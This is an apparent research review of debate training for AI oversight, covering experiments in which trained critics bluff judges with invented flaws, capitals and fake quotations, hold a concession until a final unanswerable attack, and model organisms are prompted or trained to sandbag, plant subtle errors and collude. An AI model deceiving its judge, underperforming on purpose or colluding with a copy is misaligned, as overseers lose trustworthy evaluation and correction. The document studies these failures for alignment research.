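Answerers from later in the run won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through, while critics improved against a fixed answerer for roughly the first 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points. Validation accuracy levelled off at about the same time as the answerer's progress, which suggests that the plateau isn't only due to slow learning.

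The researchers saw no clear cycles either. If the answerer and critic had kept switching tricks to counter each other, each new critic should have kept beating slightly older answerers, but that pattern disappeared early on.

Comparing win rates between checkpoints is a useful check on training but a poor test of whether the critic spares the answerer, because it measures only whether one critic does better than another. If every critic in the run had ignored the same kind of flaw, they would all have scored the same on it, and the game would have looked stable. A critic that stopped improving after a quarter of the run may have exhausted the flaws it could find, or the flaws this judge would accept.

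### From conceding to objecting

Most of the debate runs began with a prompt that described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. It told the critic to confirm the answer if it was right and, if it was wrong, to explain the single error that changed the result. It also described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the role.

The critic often conceded at the start of training but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the answer and told the critic never to suggest that the answer was correct. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both prompts, so the reward had overridden the other prompt's instruction to confirm correct answers.

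Suppose the answer is right and all eight of the judge's verdicts would normally favour it. A critic that confirms the answer earns 0, while one that invents an objection and thereby changes one of the eight verdicts in one debate out of four earns an average of 0.125 / 4, or about 0.03. Although this reward is small, training will favour the objection as long as noise in the verdicts doesn't hide the difference.

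This makes the drop in concessions harder to interpret. A concession to a wrong answer is sparing, or at least a missed flaw, but conceding to a right answer follows the prompt. At peak accuracy, about three quarters of the validation answers were right. If a critic rarely concedes, most of its objections must therefore be to answers with a correct result, though some of those answers may contain real gaps in their reasoning. The researchers studied concessions by reading transcripts with some automated help, and they give no separate rates for right and wrong answers. Deference clearly declined, but without those rates we can't tell how much of the decline improved the critic.

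Some of the later objections were good. In one transcript, the answerer had to minimise an expression over three positive numbers and picked a boundary value without checking that any such numbers could reach it. The critic pointed out that at this value the cubic equation in the solution has only one real root rather than the required three. The judge worked through the claim and rejected the answer.

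Another transcript shows the critic bluffing. The answerer had found both correct solutions to a problem about a geometric sequence, 64 and 1/4, and had separately checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic called this check contradictory and declared the answer wrong. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with the answerer.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the trained critic relied mainly on two strategies. It pointed out steps that the answerer really had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also objected to ambiguous wording in the problem, such as whether numbers had to be real. These objections won a few verdicts but rarely a majority.

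### Winning without finding a flaw

Those results depend on the word limits for critiques. Without them, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the research that the answerer's accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs.

A collapse like this is plausible given how the answerer is rewarded. If the critic wins whatever the answer, r is close to zero for right and wrong answers alike, and the judge no longer rewards the answerer for solving problems correctly. That alone would only stop it from improving. For accuracy to fall, something else has to change the weights in a way that makes answers worse, such as random noise in the remaining rewards, a tendency for certain wrong answers to survive the critic's attacks, or interference from the model's training as a critic.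 The researchers don't say which of these happened.

Kenton and colleagues report that even with the limits, the critic used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against an answer because of some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They attribute part of the critic's advantage to the order of play, since the critic can adapt its attack to the answer, while the answerer must prepare for every attack in advance. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the answerer's accuracy remained stable.

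The researchers think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. Word limits are a crude restriction because they leave less room for bluffing but also for explaining a subtle error.

A second set of runs used a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations, claimed that the answerer had misread the question, and put its accusations in capitals. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. This judge was much less reliable than the standard one, but it still did better with this critic than with none.

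The weaker judge did even better when the answerer could reply to the critique, with accuracy close to that of the standard judge without a reply. The answerer's replies were not well argued and, like the critiques, used capitals and accusations. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, allowing a reply had made no difference.

How the judge treats an objection probably explains some of this. Elasky and colleagues, who tested debate without training, found that it helps only if the judge treats the critic's position as a claim to check rather than summarising it as testimony. The prompt for the standard judge in the Gemini runs warned that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution, and that judge had space to work through the mathematics, whereas a judge limited to 50 words has little chance to check anything.

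### Rising accuracy with a misled judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent project that also trained one model in both roles on competition mathematics. That project used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, and the easier MATH dataset. The Qwen answerer became more accurate, and its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

In the Qwen runs, the judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or the original Qwen model. With the smaller judge, debate produced better answers than training without a critic, but worse answers than training on the true answers. With the stronger judge, these differences largely disappeared. The published comparison covers a single random seed, so the ranking could change with more runs.

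The critic did the most damage in a four-turn version, in which it critiqued the answer, the answerer replied, and the critic spoke last. After about 50 training steps, the smaller judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The critic had learned to say at first that the answer appeared correct, then condemn it harshly in the final turn, when the answerer could no longer respond.

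The critic's concession in its first critique was part of a tactic for winning, but anyone who read only that critique would have thought the critic was sparing the answerer. This is a good reason to judge a critic by the whole debate and by its effect on the verdict.

The answerer could still improve because training only requires correct answers to earn more reward than wrong ones on average. In a hypothetical case where the misled judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 0.08 more on average, so training reinforces correct answers even though the judge rejects 90% of them. This advantage disappears once the critic wins equally often against both kinds of answer, which may have happened in the Gemini runs without word limits.

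At the start of training, the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The Gemini model had more to learn, both as answerer and as critic. The Gemini critic also worked under a word limit and faced a fairly capable judge.

The two projects' findings are more similar once we account for these differences. With a weak judge, the Gemini critic bluffed too, and the judge's reliability fell. Turn order also seems to matter in both projects. The extra round helped the Gemini judge when the answerer spoke last, and the Qwen judge did worst when the critic spoke last. This comparison is only suggestive because the models, judges and problems differ.

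### Does the critic need to learn?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the answerer is essential. They base this on the preliminary runs with frozen critics and on others that allowed draws, none of which did better than training with the judge alone.

These runs are not strong evidence because the researchers describe them in too little detail. The effect of a draw depends on the reward each side gets for it, and the researchers don't say what those rewards were or whether critics learned to settle for draws. The frozen critics were finished models that the researchers accessed through an API, and they may have differed from the trained critics in ways other than having fixed weights. The results show that some versions of debate with a fixed critic fail, but they don't isolate the cause.

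In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a method that involves no training to optimise the critic, and found little benefit. For each of 28 questions, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers and 50 critiques of every answer. The questions covered programming, formal proofs in the language Lean, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each critique and gave a probability that the answer was correct.

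The researchers then imitated the effect of training by selection. An unoptimised critic picks one of the 50 critiques at random. A "best-of-m" critic draws m of them, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that lowers the judge's score most. If the critiques are ranked from 1, the least damaging, to 50, the most damaging, the critic uses the one ranked i with probability

(i/50)^m − ((i − 1)/50)^m.

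The most damaging critique has a probability of 2% with m = 1 and 18% with m = 10. The researchers score each answer by its average performance against this critic and select answers in the same way, keeping the highest-scoring ones. They can then vary each side's effort separately and measure how often the selected answer is correct.

On the programming questions, selecting answers by the judge's opinion alone made the judge more confident and the answers less accurate. Adding an unoptimised critic reversed this. Replacing that critic with a best-of-10 critic barely changed accuracy in any of the three subjects.

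Arcadia Alignment treats this as a null result and doesn't claim that optimising the critic is useless. Stronger selection leaves fewer distinct critiques, so the estimates become noisier just when an effect might appear. A tree of debates, including replies to the critiques, cost about $500 per question, so the sample was small. The group suggests that a stronger critic might help once the answerer has learned to beat the fixed critic.

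A follow-up by the group found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques made a large difference, because it gave a steadier estimate of each answer. Choosing the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions when the answerer could reply.

The group's example also shows that a damaging critique needn't be accurate. One program uses the formula NM(NM + N − 1) to calculate the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a network with N arms of length M. The formula is right for the sample case, N = M = 2. The more successful critique tests N = 2 and M = 1, where the formula gives 6, and wrongly states that the correct value is 4. The judge's probability that the program is correct drops to zero, compared with 0.59 for a critique that found no counterexample.

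The formula and the critique's figure are both wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict but relied on a false calculation. The correct value is 5, because the walk starts between two end points, reaches one of them in a single step, and then needs four more steps on average to reach the other.

The two groups' conclusions about fixed critics may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment told its critics that their only job was to argue that the answer was wrong, and forbade them to concede. The Gemini critic's usual prompt allowed it to concede, and at first it often did. If the frozen critics had a similar prompt, they would have kept conceding throughout the run, whereas a trained critic would have learned to stop. A better prompt might then achieve some of what training did in the Gemini runs. The researchers could test this by freezing a critic instructed never to concede.

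Reinforcement learning can also teach the answerer a trick that works on every question, which selection among 50 answers to one question can't do. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of selection. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, they found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. Over thousands of updates, an answerer could learn to exploit a fixed critic, much as the game-playing model described earlier exploited its fixed opponent. The null result from selection is therefore weak evidence against training the critic, though it suggests that an ordinary critic provides much of the early benefit.

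### Critics with no reason to collude

None of these experiments found a trained critic that systematically let wrong answers pass. The researchers instead found critics that attacked correct answers, exaggerated small gaps and exploited the judge's bias toward length or emphatic language. A developer who monitored only for collusion would have missed the problem that ruined the runs without word limits.

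This result is encouraging evidence that zero-sum rewards can overcome a critic's deference to the answerer. The Gemini critic shared all its weights with the answerer and initially tended to agree with it, but the reward still trained the two roles to oppose each other, at least on mathematics problems with a judge that could follow many of the objections.

The evidence is much less informative about a critic with an interest in hiding flaws. In the main runs, a wrong answer to a competition problem served no purpose that both copies might share, so the outside interest b from the earlier game was probably zero. Kenton and colleagues also ran tests in which they prompted players to mislead the judge, but they describe prompted misalignment as a relatively mild stress test.

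Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that models which are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. Their training starts from models that are "initially not so misaligned that they collude" and aims to keep them from drifting into collusion. They therefore advise developers who want to use debate to catch bad behaviour after deployment to train the models for debate first. These developers still need some other reason to believe the model was not colluding when training began.

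## Experiments with models made to hold back

Researchers don't know of any model that colludes for reasons of its own, so they make models that hold back and observe how training changes them. A model deliberately given a fault is called a model organism. Brown, Kirch and colleagues ran two such experiments on debate, and Kenton and colleagues tried something similar using only prompts. The models mostly stopped holding back in the runs by Kenton and colleagues but continued to hold back throughout both experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues. The zero-sum reward doesn't seem to explain the difference.

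### A critic that defers on health questions

The first experiment by Brown and colleagues uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A frozen model answers the questions and lies on a random half of them. The critic, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, agrees or disagrees with each answer and is the only model trained.

To create the fault, the researchers prompted the critic to accept health claims uncritically, then trained it on its responses with the prompt removed. After training, the critic deferred on health questions without being told to, but remained capable on other subjects.

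The researchers kept only questions that the critic had answered correctly when asked directly. A lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most cases in which the critic accepted a false answer about health. However, they asked each question only once, so the critic probably got a few right by guessing.

The critic caught 56% of the lies about health before this preparation and 8% after it. Even the unmodified model accepted nearly half of the lies, although it could answer the questions itself and nobody had taught it to defer.

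Reinforcement learning then gave the critic a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With a judge that penalised every accepted lie, the critic's detection rate was about 58%, 64% and 74% in its last three tests, and was still rising when training stopped after 6,380 steps. A control that had never acquired the habit had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The tests during training used only about 54 questions, so each rate could be off by ten points or more.

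The reward slowly undid the habit, and by the end the critic was catching more lies than the unmodified model had. A shortage of objections probably doesn't fully explain the slowness, because a critic that objects 8% of the time will object at least once in 74% of groups of 16. But that figure assumes the same rate on every question, and an 8% average could include many questions on which the critic almost never objected.

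Brown and colleagues also chose a training method that makes recovery easier. NGRPO, a variant of GRPO, can learn even when every response in a group is wrong, by making those responses less probable. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the judge, but it leaves out one of the main ways a critic could block training, which is to produce groups in which every response gets the same reward.

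### Weaker judges and slower recovery

The researchers then weakened the judge so that, when the critic accepted a lie about health, the judge penalised the critic only with probability c and otherwise gave it the full reward of 1. The critic always received 1 for catching the lie, so the correct verdict remained the best choice for all four values of c in the experiment. The table shows the rewards for each value.

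| c | Average reward for accepting a lie | Gain from catching it | Standard deviation of the reward for accepting | Noise relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

The weaker the judge, the further the critic lagged behind a control trained with the same judge. Brown and colleagues think the smaller penalty is the more likely cause, but they acknowledge their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the added noise. The noise is greatest at c = 0.5, but the lag kept growing as c fell to 0.1, which seems to favour their explanation.

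It isn't decisive, because the noise still grows relative to the gain as c falls. A learner needs about nine times as many samples at c = 0.1 as at c = 0.5 to tell the two choices apart with the same confidence. An experiment with a judge that always gave a reward of exactly 1 − c for an accepted lie would settle the question, but the researchers didn't run one.

They tried two language models as judges. These performed as well as, or slightly worse than, artificial judges that penalised accepted lies equally often. One possible reason for the worse results is that a language model makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so the critic can keep deferring on questions where the judge never penalises it. An artificial judge errs at random, so deference on any question may eventually be penalised. In follow-up work still in progress, Brown and colleagues find that an evaluator with a fixed set of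 inputs it never penalises also delays recovery.

### The critic's reward in this experiment

The judge rewarded the critic for being right about the answer, and the frozen liar neither gained nor lost anything, so the game was not zero-sum. By contrast, a critic that earns 1 − r increases its reward by changing the judge's verdict. If the judge always ruled correctly whatever the critic wrote, that critic would get 1 for every lie and 0 for every true answer, and no critique would earn more than any other.

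Learning to persuade a judge may well be harder than learning to give a correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues used the true labels to train two critics on answers from a frozen model. They rewarded one for classifying the answers correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded the other when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too noisy or too unlikely to change its verdict.

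The health experiment is therefore good evidence that a direct reward can weaken a trained-in habit of deference, but that the habit may still last a long time. It doesn't show how fast a reward of 1 − r would weaken it, and it can't show anything about shared weights, since the liar never trained.

### Two copies with the same instruction

The second experiment by Brown and colleagues does combine shared weights with zero-sum rewards. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played both the answerer and the critic. It had first learned to answer every MMLU question wrongly, with convincing reasoning that didn't reveal that the errors were deliberate. During debate training, a prompt told both debaters to answer normally except on health questions, where they were always to choose option A. In some runs the prompt gave this as a plain instruction, and in others as part of playing a covertly misaligned AI.

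The answerer defended an answer, and the critic replied and gave its own answer. In longer debates both took further turns, and they could agree or change their answers at any point. The judge was either an automatic check against the true answer or a Qwen3 model of one of several sizes. Training lasted 256 steps of 128 debates each. About 14% of the questions, or roughly 18 debates per step, were about health.

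The other subjects served as a check that training worked at all. It did, since the answerer's accuracy on them rose toward that of the original model. Its accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly. Longer debates slowed that recovery further and slightly reduced recovery on the other subjects too.

This looks at first like successful collusion. A zero-sum reward can't penalise both debaters at once, so if both choose A and A is wrong, the judge can at most call it a tie, and the debate provides little training signal. Each extra round would also give the debaters another chance to settle on A, and to turn the judge against whichever debater hadn't chosen A first.

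But Brown and colleagues found that the debaters agreed less often on health questions than on others, whereas colluding debaters would have agreed more often. Agreement is an indirect measure of collusion, since two debaters could disagree about the answer and still both keep quiet about a particular flaw. In this experiment, though, the instruction was to give the same answer, so it's hard to see how the debaters could have colluded successfully while agreeing less.

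The debaters also often revealed why they were choosing a wrong answer, Brown and colleagues report in the companion post on their framework. The researchers had a language model with no information about the prompts tag features of many transcripts, then compared the tags with the judge's rewards. Revealing the reason was associated with a lower reward, and choosing A was associated with a larger penalty than choosing another wrong answer. The debaters followed the instruction less as training went on.

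So holding back lowered the reward, and the reward changed the weights. Of the five stages by which training removes a behaviour, only generalisation remained as a suspected point of failure. This is also consistent with the choice of judge having little effect in this experiment, since a more accurate reward wouldn't help much if the problem arose after the reward had changed the weights.

### Learning that stopped transferring

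To test this, the researchers changed the share of health questions in training and repeated the runs with and without the instruction to hold back.

| Health questions in training | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% | Slow recovery on health, faster elsewhere | Fast recovery on both |
| 50% | The same fairly slow recovery on both | Fast recovery on both |
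| None | Very little recovery on health | Almost as much recovery on health as elsewhere |

Without the instruction, the model learned to answer correctly again on the questions it was trained on, and this carried over to the others. With the instruction, each group of questions improved mainly through its own examples. In the even mix, the health questions made up half of each batch and didn't lag, which suggests that trying to hold back had not itself protected them from training.

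Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting. In their explanation, the model starts its response to a health question by reasoning about the instruction to fail. The rest of the response then follows from a context that never came up on the other subjects, so what the model learned there about answering correctly doesn't apply. For this to happen, the model only has to start thinking about holding back, whether or not it does so competently.

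When the researchers had the debaters write a haiku before answering the targeted questions, learning didn't split in the same way. They suspect that the extra reasoning has to be relevant to the answer, but they have no precise definition of this, and they say that splitting may not be the best explanation of their results.

The closest precedent they know of is research on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off and that survives safety training on inputs without the trigger. In the debate runs, however, the split appears to work in both directions, and the prompt alone produced it.

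Brown and colleagues mention another possibility but haven't explored it. Training on the other subjects may have improved the model's answers on health, with the instruction hiding the improvement. They could check this by taking a model trained with the instruction and testing it on health questions without the instruction. High accuracy would mean that the learning had transferred and that the instruction was suppressing it.

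The distinction matters for a critic that spares the answerer. Suppose the critic reports ordinary bugs but, when it notices a weakness planted by its copy, first reasons that it should not report it. Rewarding it for reporting ordinary bugs may then never teach it to report planted ones. The training on inserted flaws that Redwood Research proposed would be more likely to work if the inserted flaws set off the same reasoning, because training would then correct the critic in the context where it holds back.

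The self-play experiment has two gaps as a test of zero-sum rewards. It mainly measures the accuracy of the answerer's final answers rather than how often the critic let a wrong answer pass. It also has no matching debate runs under a different reward scheme, so we can say that zero-sum rewards did not quickly remove the holding back, but not whether another reward would have done better or worse.

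### Prompts that told both roles to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tested prompted misalignment in their mathematics debates. They told the answerer to solve each problem privately, then introduce one subtle error that changed the final answer and hide it from the judge. In some runs, they also told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong answers and inventing flaws in right ones.

Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak in every version. At first, the answerer made inexplicable leaps and sometimes revealed its instructions, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the prompt and solved the problems. Kenton and colleagues think solving them was the easier way to win.

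An answerer with the same prompt but no critic also went back to solving problems, so the debate wasn't necessary for this. The answerer did so because the judge rewarded correct answers more often than wrong ones. It then began to exploit the judge, as it did without the prompt. This happened more slowly than usual with the weakened judge, probably because the answerer had spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction.

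The runs in which both roles had misleading prompts come closest to a test of collusion. The researchers ran these only with the weakened judge. At first, the critic often missed blatant errors or accepted plainly wrong mathematics, as a critic trying to spare the answerer would. By late training, it was inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing. The answerer's peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debate, but the judge became less reliable.

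The reward scheme accounts for this pattern quite well. The prompt instructed the critic to defend wrong answers and raise false objections to right ones, but its reward, 1 − r, was higher when the answer was rejected. Training therefore discouraged the critic from defending wrong answers while still rewarding false objections to right ones. As the answerer solved more problems, more of the debates involved right answers.

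This is mildly encouraging about sparing, at least when a prompt causes it. But Kenton and colleagues don't report how often the late critic conceded to wrong answers, and once the answerer had stopped planting errors, the critic had much less to conceal. So the critic could have kept some of its leniency without affecting the answerer's accuracy.

How much the misled judge matters depends on what the developer wants from debate. In a post about the research, Kenton and colleagues say they plan to keep only the answerer's first response after training and discard the rest of the debate, so they mostly don't mind a critic that lies if the answerer still learns to be correct. The lying would be a problem for a developer who wanted to use the critic to check a model's work in deployment.

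### Why the holding back lasted in some runs

One difference is whether the fault came from a prompt or from training. Jang and colleagues compared the two in a test of writing efficient code for graphics processors. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to underperform recovered within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A version trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps. On another coding benchmark, all their prompted models recovered substantially within 150 steps.

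This would explain why prompted misalignment disappeared in the mathematics debates and why the health critic's habit faded slowly. It doesn't explain the self-play experiment, where the fault also came from a prompt. The model had already learned to answer wrongly, but it quickly unlearned this on every subject when it wasn't prompted to hold back.

The training mix seems a better explanation for that case. The misleading prompts in the mathematics runs applied to the whole task, so every correction took place in the context where the model was supposed to hold back. The model had no ordinary problems to learn from separately, so its learning could not fail to transfer from them. In the self-play runs, only about one debate in seven took place in the context where the model was supposed to hold back. Splitting might also have contributed to the health critic's slow recovery, but Brown and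 colleagues report no test of this.

How a model holds back probably matters as well. Jang and colleagues trained models to fail multiple-choice biology questions in two ways. A model trained to pick any wrong answer was easy to correct, and its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%. One trained to pick the shortest answer didn't improve at all, even though it followed its rule only about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first model. A fixed rule tends to give every response in a group the same reward, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

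The answerer in the mathematics debates had to solve each problem before it could plant an error, while a critic that approves every claim about health follows a much easier rule. The critic should therefore be harder to correct, which matches the results, but the comparison is weak because the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, the mathematics runs used a larger model and updated all its weights, while both experiments by Brown and colleagues trained only adapters.

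A few runs could separate these explanations:

- Kenton and colleagues could give the misleading prompt on only 14% of problems. If splitting is the cause, accuracy on those problems should recover slowly. If it recovers as fast as before, the difference probably lies in the model or the training method.
- Brown and colleagues could put their deferential critic into a game that pays it 1 − r, and compare its recovery with that of an identical critic paid for correct verdicts. This would measure what the zero-sum reward itself contributes.
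- The same game could be run with separate weights for the answerer. If the critic then learned to report flaws sooner, sharing weights would be part of the problem.

For the last two, the most useful measure would be how often the critic reports flaws the researchers already know about, with its false objections counted separately.

Such a test would also benefit from a more realistic critic than one that defers on every health question. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) trains models to scan code for vulnerabilities and withhold the ones that are hard to find. An overseer, either a person or a weaker trusted model, has to check the work without knowing the truth. This withholding is very close to sparing. The paper aims to recover hidden knowledge from a model already under suspicion, so it leaves open whether a zero-sum reward would train the withholding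 away.

### What a planted fault cannot show

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know where to look for it. Brown and colleagues call this an unfair advantage over real situations, because they could choose exactly how many health questions to include. A developer who suspected a critic of going easy on copies of itself wouldn't know which flaws the critic was withholding, so the developer couldn't easily train more on them.

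Planted faults may also have a simpler internal mechanism than a disposition the model developed itself. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) used four methods to install deliberate underperformance in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with text in the prompt, such as a password, switching it on and off. According to the paper, early layers encode the intent to underperform along a single direction in the model's internal activity, and a later layer uses it in determining the answer. A capable model that worked out for itself when to hold back might have no such switch.

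Current model organisms are fairly easy to correct once developers have examples of good behaviour. Jang and colleagues took a model that underperformed whenever a tag marked a question as an evaluation, and fine-tuned it on good examples, half of them with the tag. Its accuracy on tagged questions rose from 80% to 98% in ten steps. They regard this as encouraging but expected, since their models reason openly about underperforming and learned to do so through narrow training. The examples also included the trigger, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

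The larger problem is that a planted habit serves no goal. A critic that defers on health questions gains nothing from the lies it accepts, so when training corrects it on one question, it has no reason to keep deferring on the others. A model with a goal of preserving certain flaws would have a reason. None of these experiments gives a model such a goal, so they can't test how large b must be before a critic accepts the loss of reward.

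The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Direct training can make a habit very consistent, perhaps more consistent than a plan that a model has to reconstruct in each debate. The recovery times are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for a capable model with its own reasons to hold back.

*Propensities Please* (2026) instead studies models that nobody has trained to underperform, and tests whether they deliberately fail when they believe that oversight is effective. It counts a failure only if the model had answered the same question correctly under plain conditions and a language model that reads its reasoning judges the wrong answer to be deliberate. This test can show whether a model would hold back at all, which is assumed in experiments with planted faults, but not whether training would stop the model from doing so.

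Jang and colleagues looked for exploration hacking in existing models. In one test, 12 models could learn about their supposed training by reading files. Another model classified between 18% and 23% of the responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files revealed. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it. The newest models named in the study, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro, date from 2025.

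A critic that held back this rarely would soon stop doing so if trained with a zero-sum reward, because it would still report the flaw in most of its attempts.

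## Flaws the critic cannot see

Brown and colleagues tested their critic only on questions it could answer, so ignorance rarely explains why it accepted lies about health. Developers want critics for harder questions, where a critic may accept a wrong answer because it looks right. A larger reward doesn't help in that case. In the argument for zero-sum rewards, the critic gets 0.8 for reporting a flaw and 0.1 for leaving it out, but it has that choice only if it has found the flaw.

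If the critic can't tell an answer with a wrong step from a sound one, however long it looks, it will object to the flawed answer as often as it objects to similar sound ones. A larger reward can make it object more often, but it will do so for sound and flawed answers alike. A critic that earns 1 − r gains from any objection that sways the judge, so when it can't find the flaw, it will probably object to something else, which gives the judge no information about the flaw.

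### Detection and willingness

Let e be the share of questions the answerer gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the critic can detect, and w the share of detected errors that it reports. If the judge accepts every true report and nothing else, the share of answers that are wrong and get through is

e × (1 − d × w).

The table uses invented figures for an answerer that errs on 20% of questions.

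| Critic | Errors it can detect | Share of those it reports | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, very lenient | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| Same weights, slightly lenient | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Same weights, fully willing | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Better at detection, fully willing | 80% | 100% | 4% |

Removing the last of the critic's leniency gains one percentage point, and better detection gains another six. Willingness to report errors matters much more for the very lenient critic, which could cut the share of errors that get through from 19% to 10% by reporting every error it detects. No reward can lower that rate below 10% unless the critic also learns to detect more.

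A developer who knows the true answers can measure how many errors the critic catches, but that gives only the product d × w, where d is the share of errors the critic detects and w is the share of those it reports. A critic that catches 45% of errors might detect half and report 90% of them, or detect 90% and report half. If 20% of answers start out wrong, a perfect incentive to report would still leave 10% wrong in the first case and 2% in the second.

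In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), published before anyone trained models in debates like these, Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could recognise poor answers with how well they could write critiques of them. They suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express as critiques. A critic may therefore recognise that an answer is poor without being able to explain why, and rewarding it for convincing objections helps with this only if it can learn to explain.

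### When a critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic's ability helps a judge when the critic is not trained. In each of five pairings, one model both wrote the answers and criticised them, and a weaker model judged. The critic was free to agree with the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

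In three pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only the answerer defending its own work. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference, and it was either no better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones or better by less than one point. All five models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage didn't predict where a critic would help.

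In the successful pairings, a critic with the same weights as the answerer could still give the judge useful information about the answerer's mistakes. But the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own, so the judge adopted the critic's oversights along with its insights. Most of the critic's errors were approvals of wrong answers, whereas Kenton and colleagues saw their critic attack right answers late in training. There were only five pairings, and the most capable models were all in the successful ones, so the effect of the critic's margin over the judge is hard to separate from that of general ability.

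### How often models make the same mistake

How many of the answerer's flaws a copy can detect depends on how much their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between different models' errors, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and fewer options per question, the figures were 60% and 33%.

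Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would tempt anyone, or from mistakes in the answer key, but shared origins add to it. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts an agreement rate of about 40% for two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures, and about 54% if they share both. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

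Kim and colleagues then used individual models to judge the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same developer, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. A critic that would make the same mistake as the answerer would approve the wrong answer for the same reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same effect with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If two models agree on a share c of questions, and would agree on a share c₀ by chance given how accurate each is, their similarity is

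(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of five-option questions would both be right on 64% by chance and would pick the same wrong option on another 1%, so c₀ is 0.65. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge after they controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model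 51%.

Goel and colleagues note that these are correlations, and that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable. In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found, as Kim and colleagues did, that errors become more alike across developers as models improve. Neither group measured how much errors overlap between two runs of one model under different prompts, as with an answerer and critic that share weights. That overlap is presumably higher than the overlap between different models from the same company.

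### Checking one's own answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to the critic's. Across nine benchmarks, 37 models read a problem and a proposed solution and decided whether the solution was correct. The paper's main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. In the example above, the slightly lenient critic accepts 80 right answers and 11 wrong ones out of 100, so 88% of what it accepts is right and the gain is eight points.

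Verification helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when it checked solutions from another family of models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, though they became slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. A bias toward familiar reasoning would explain this, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

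A critic could also miss most of the errors that reach it without favouring its own work. Strong reasoning models check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the errors it can find, a second check by the same model will catch few of those that remain.

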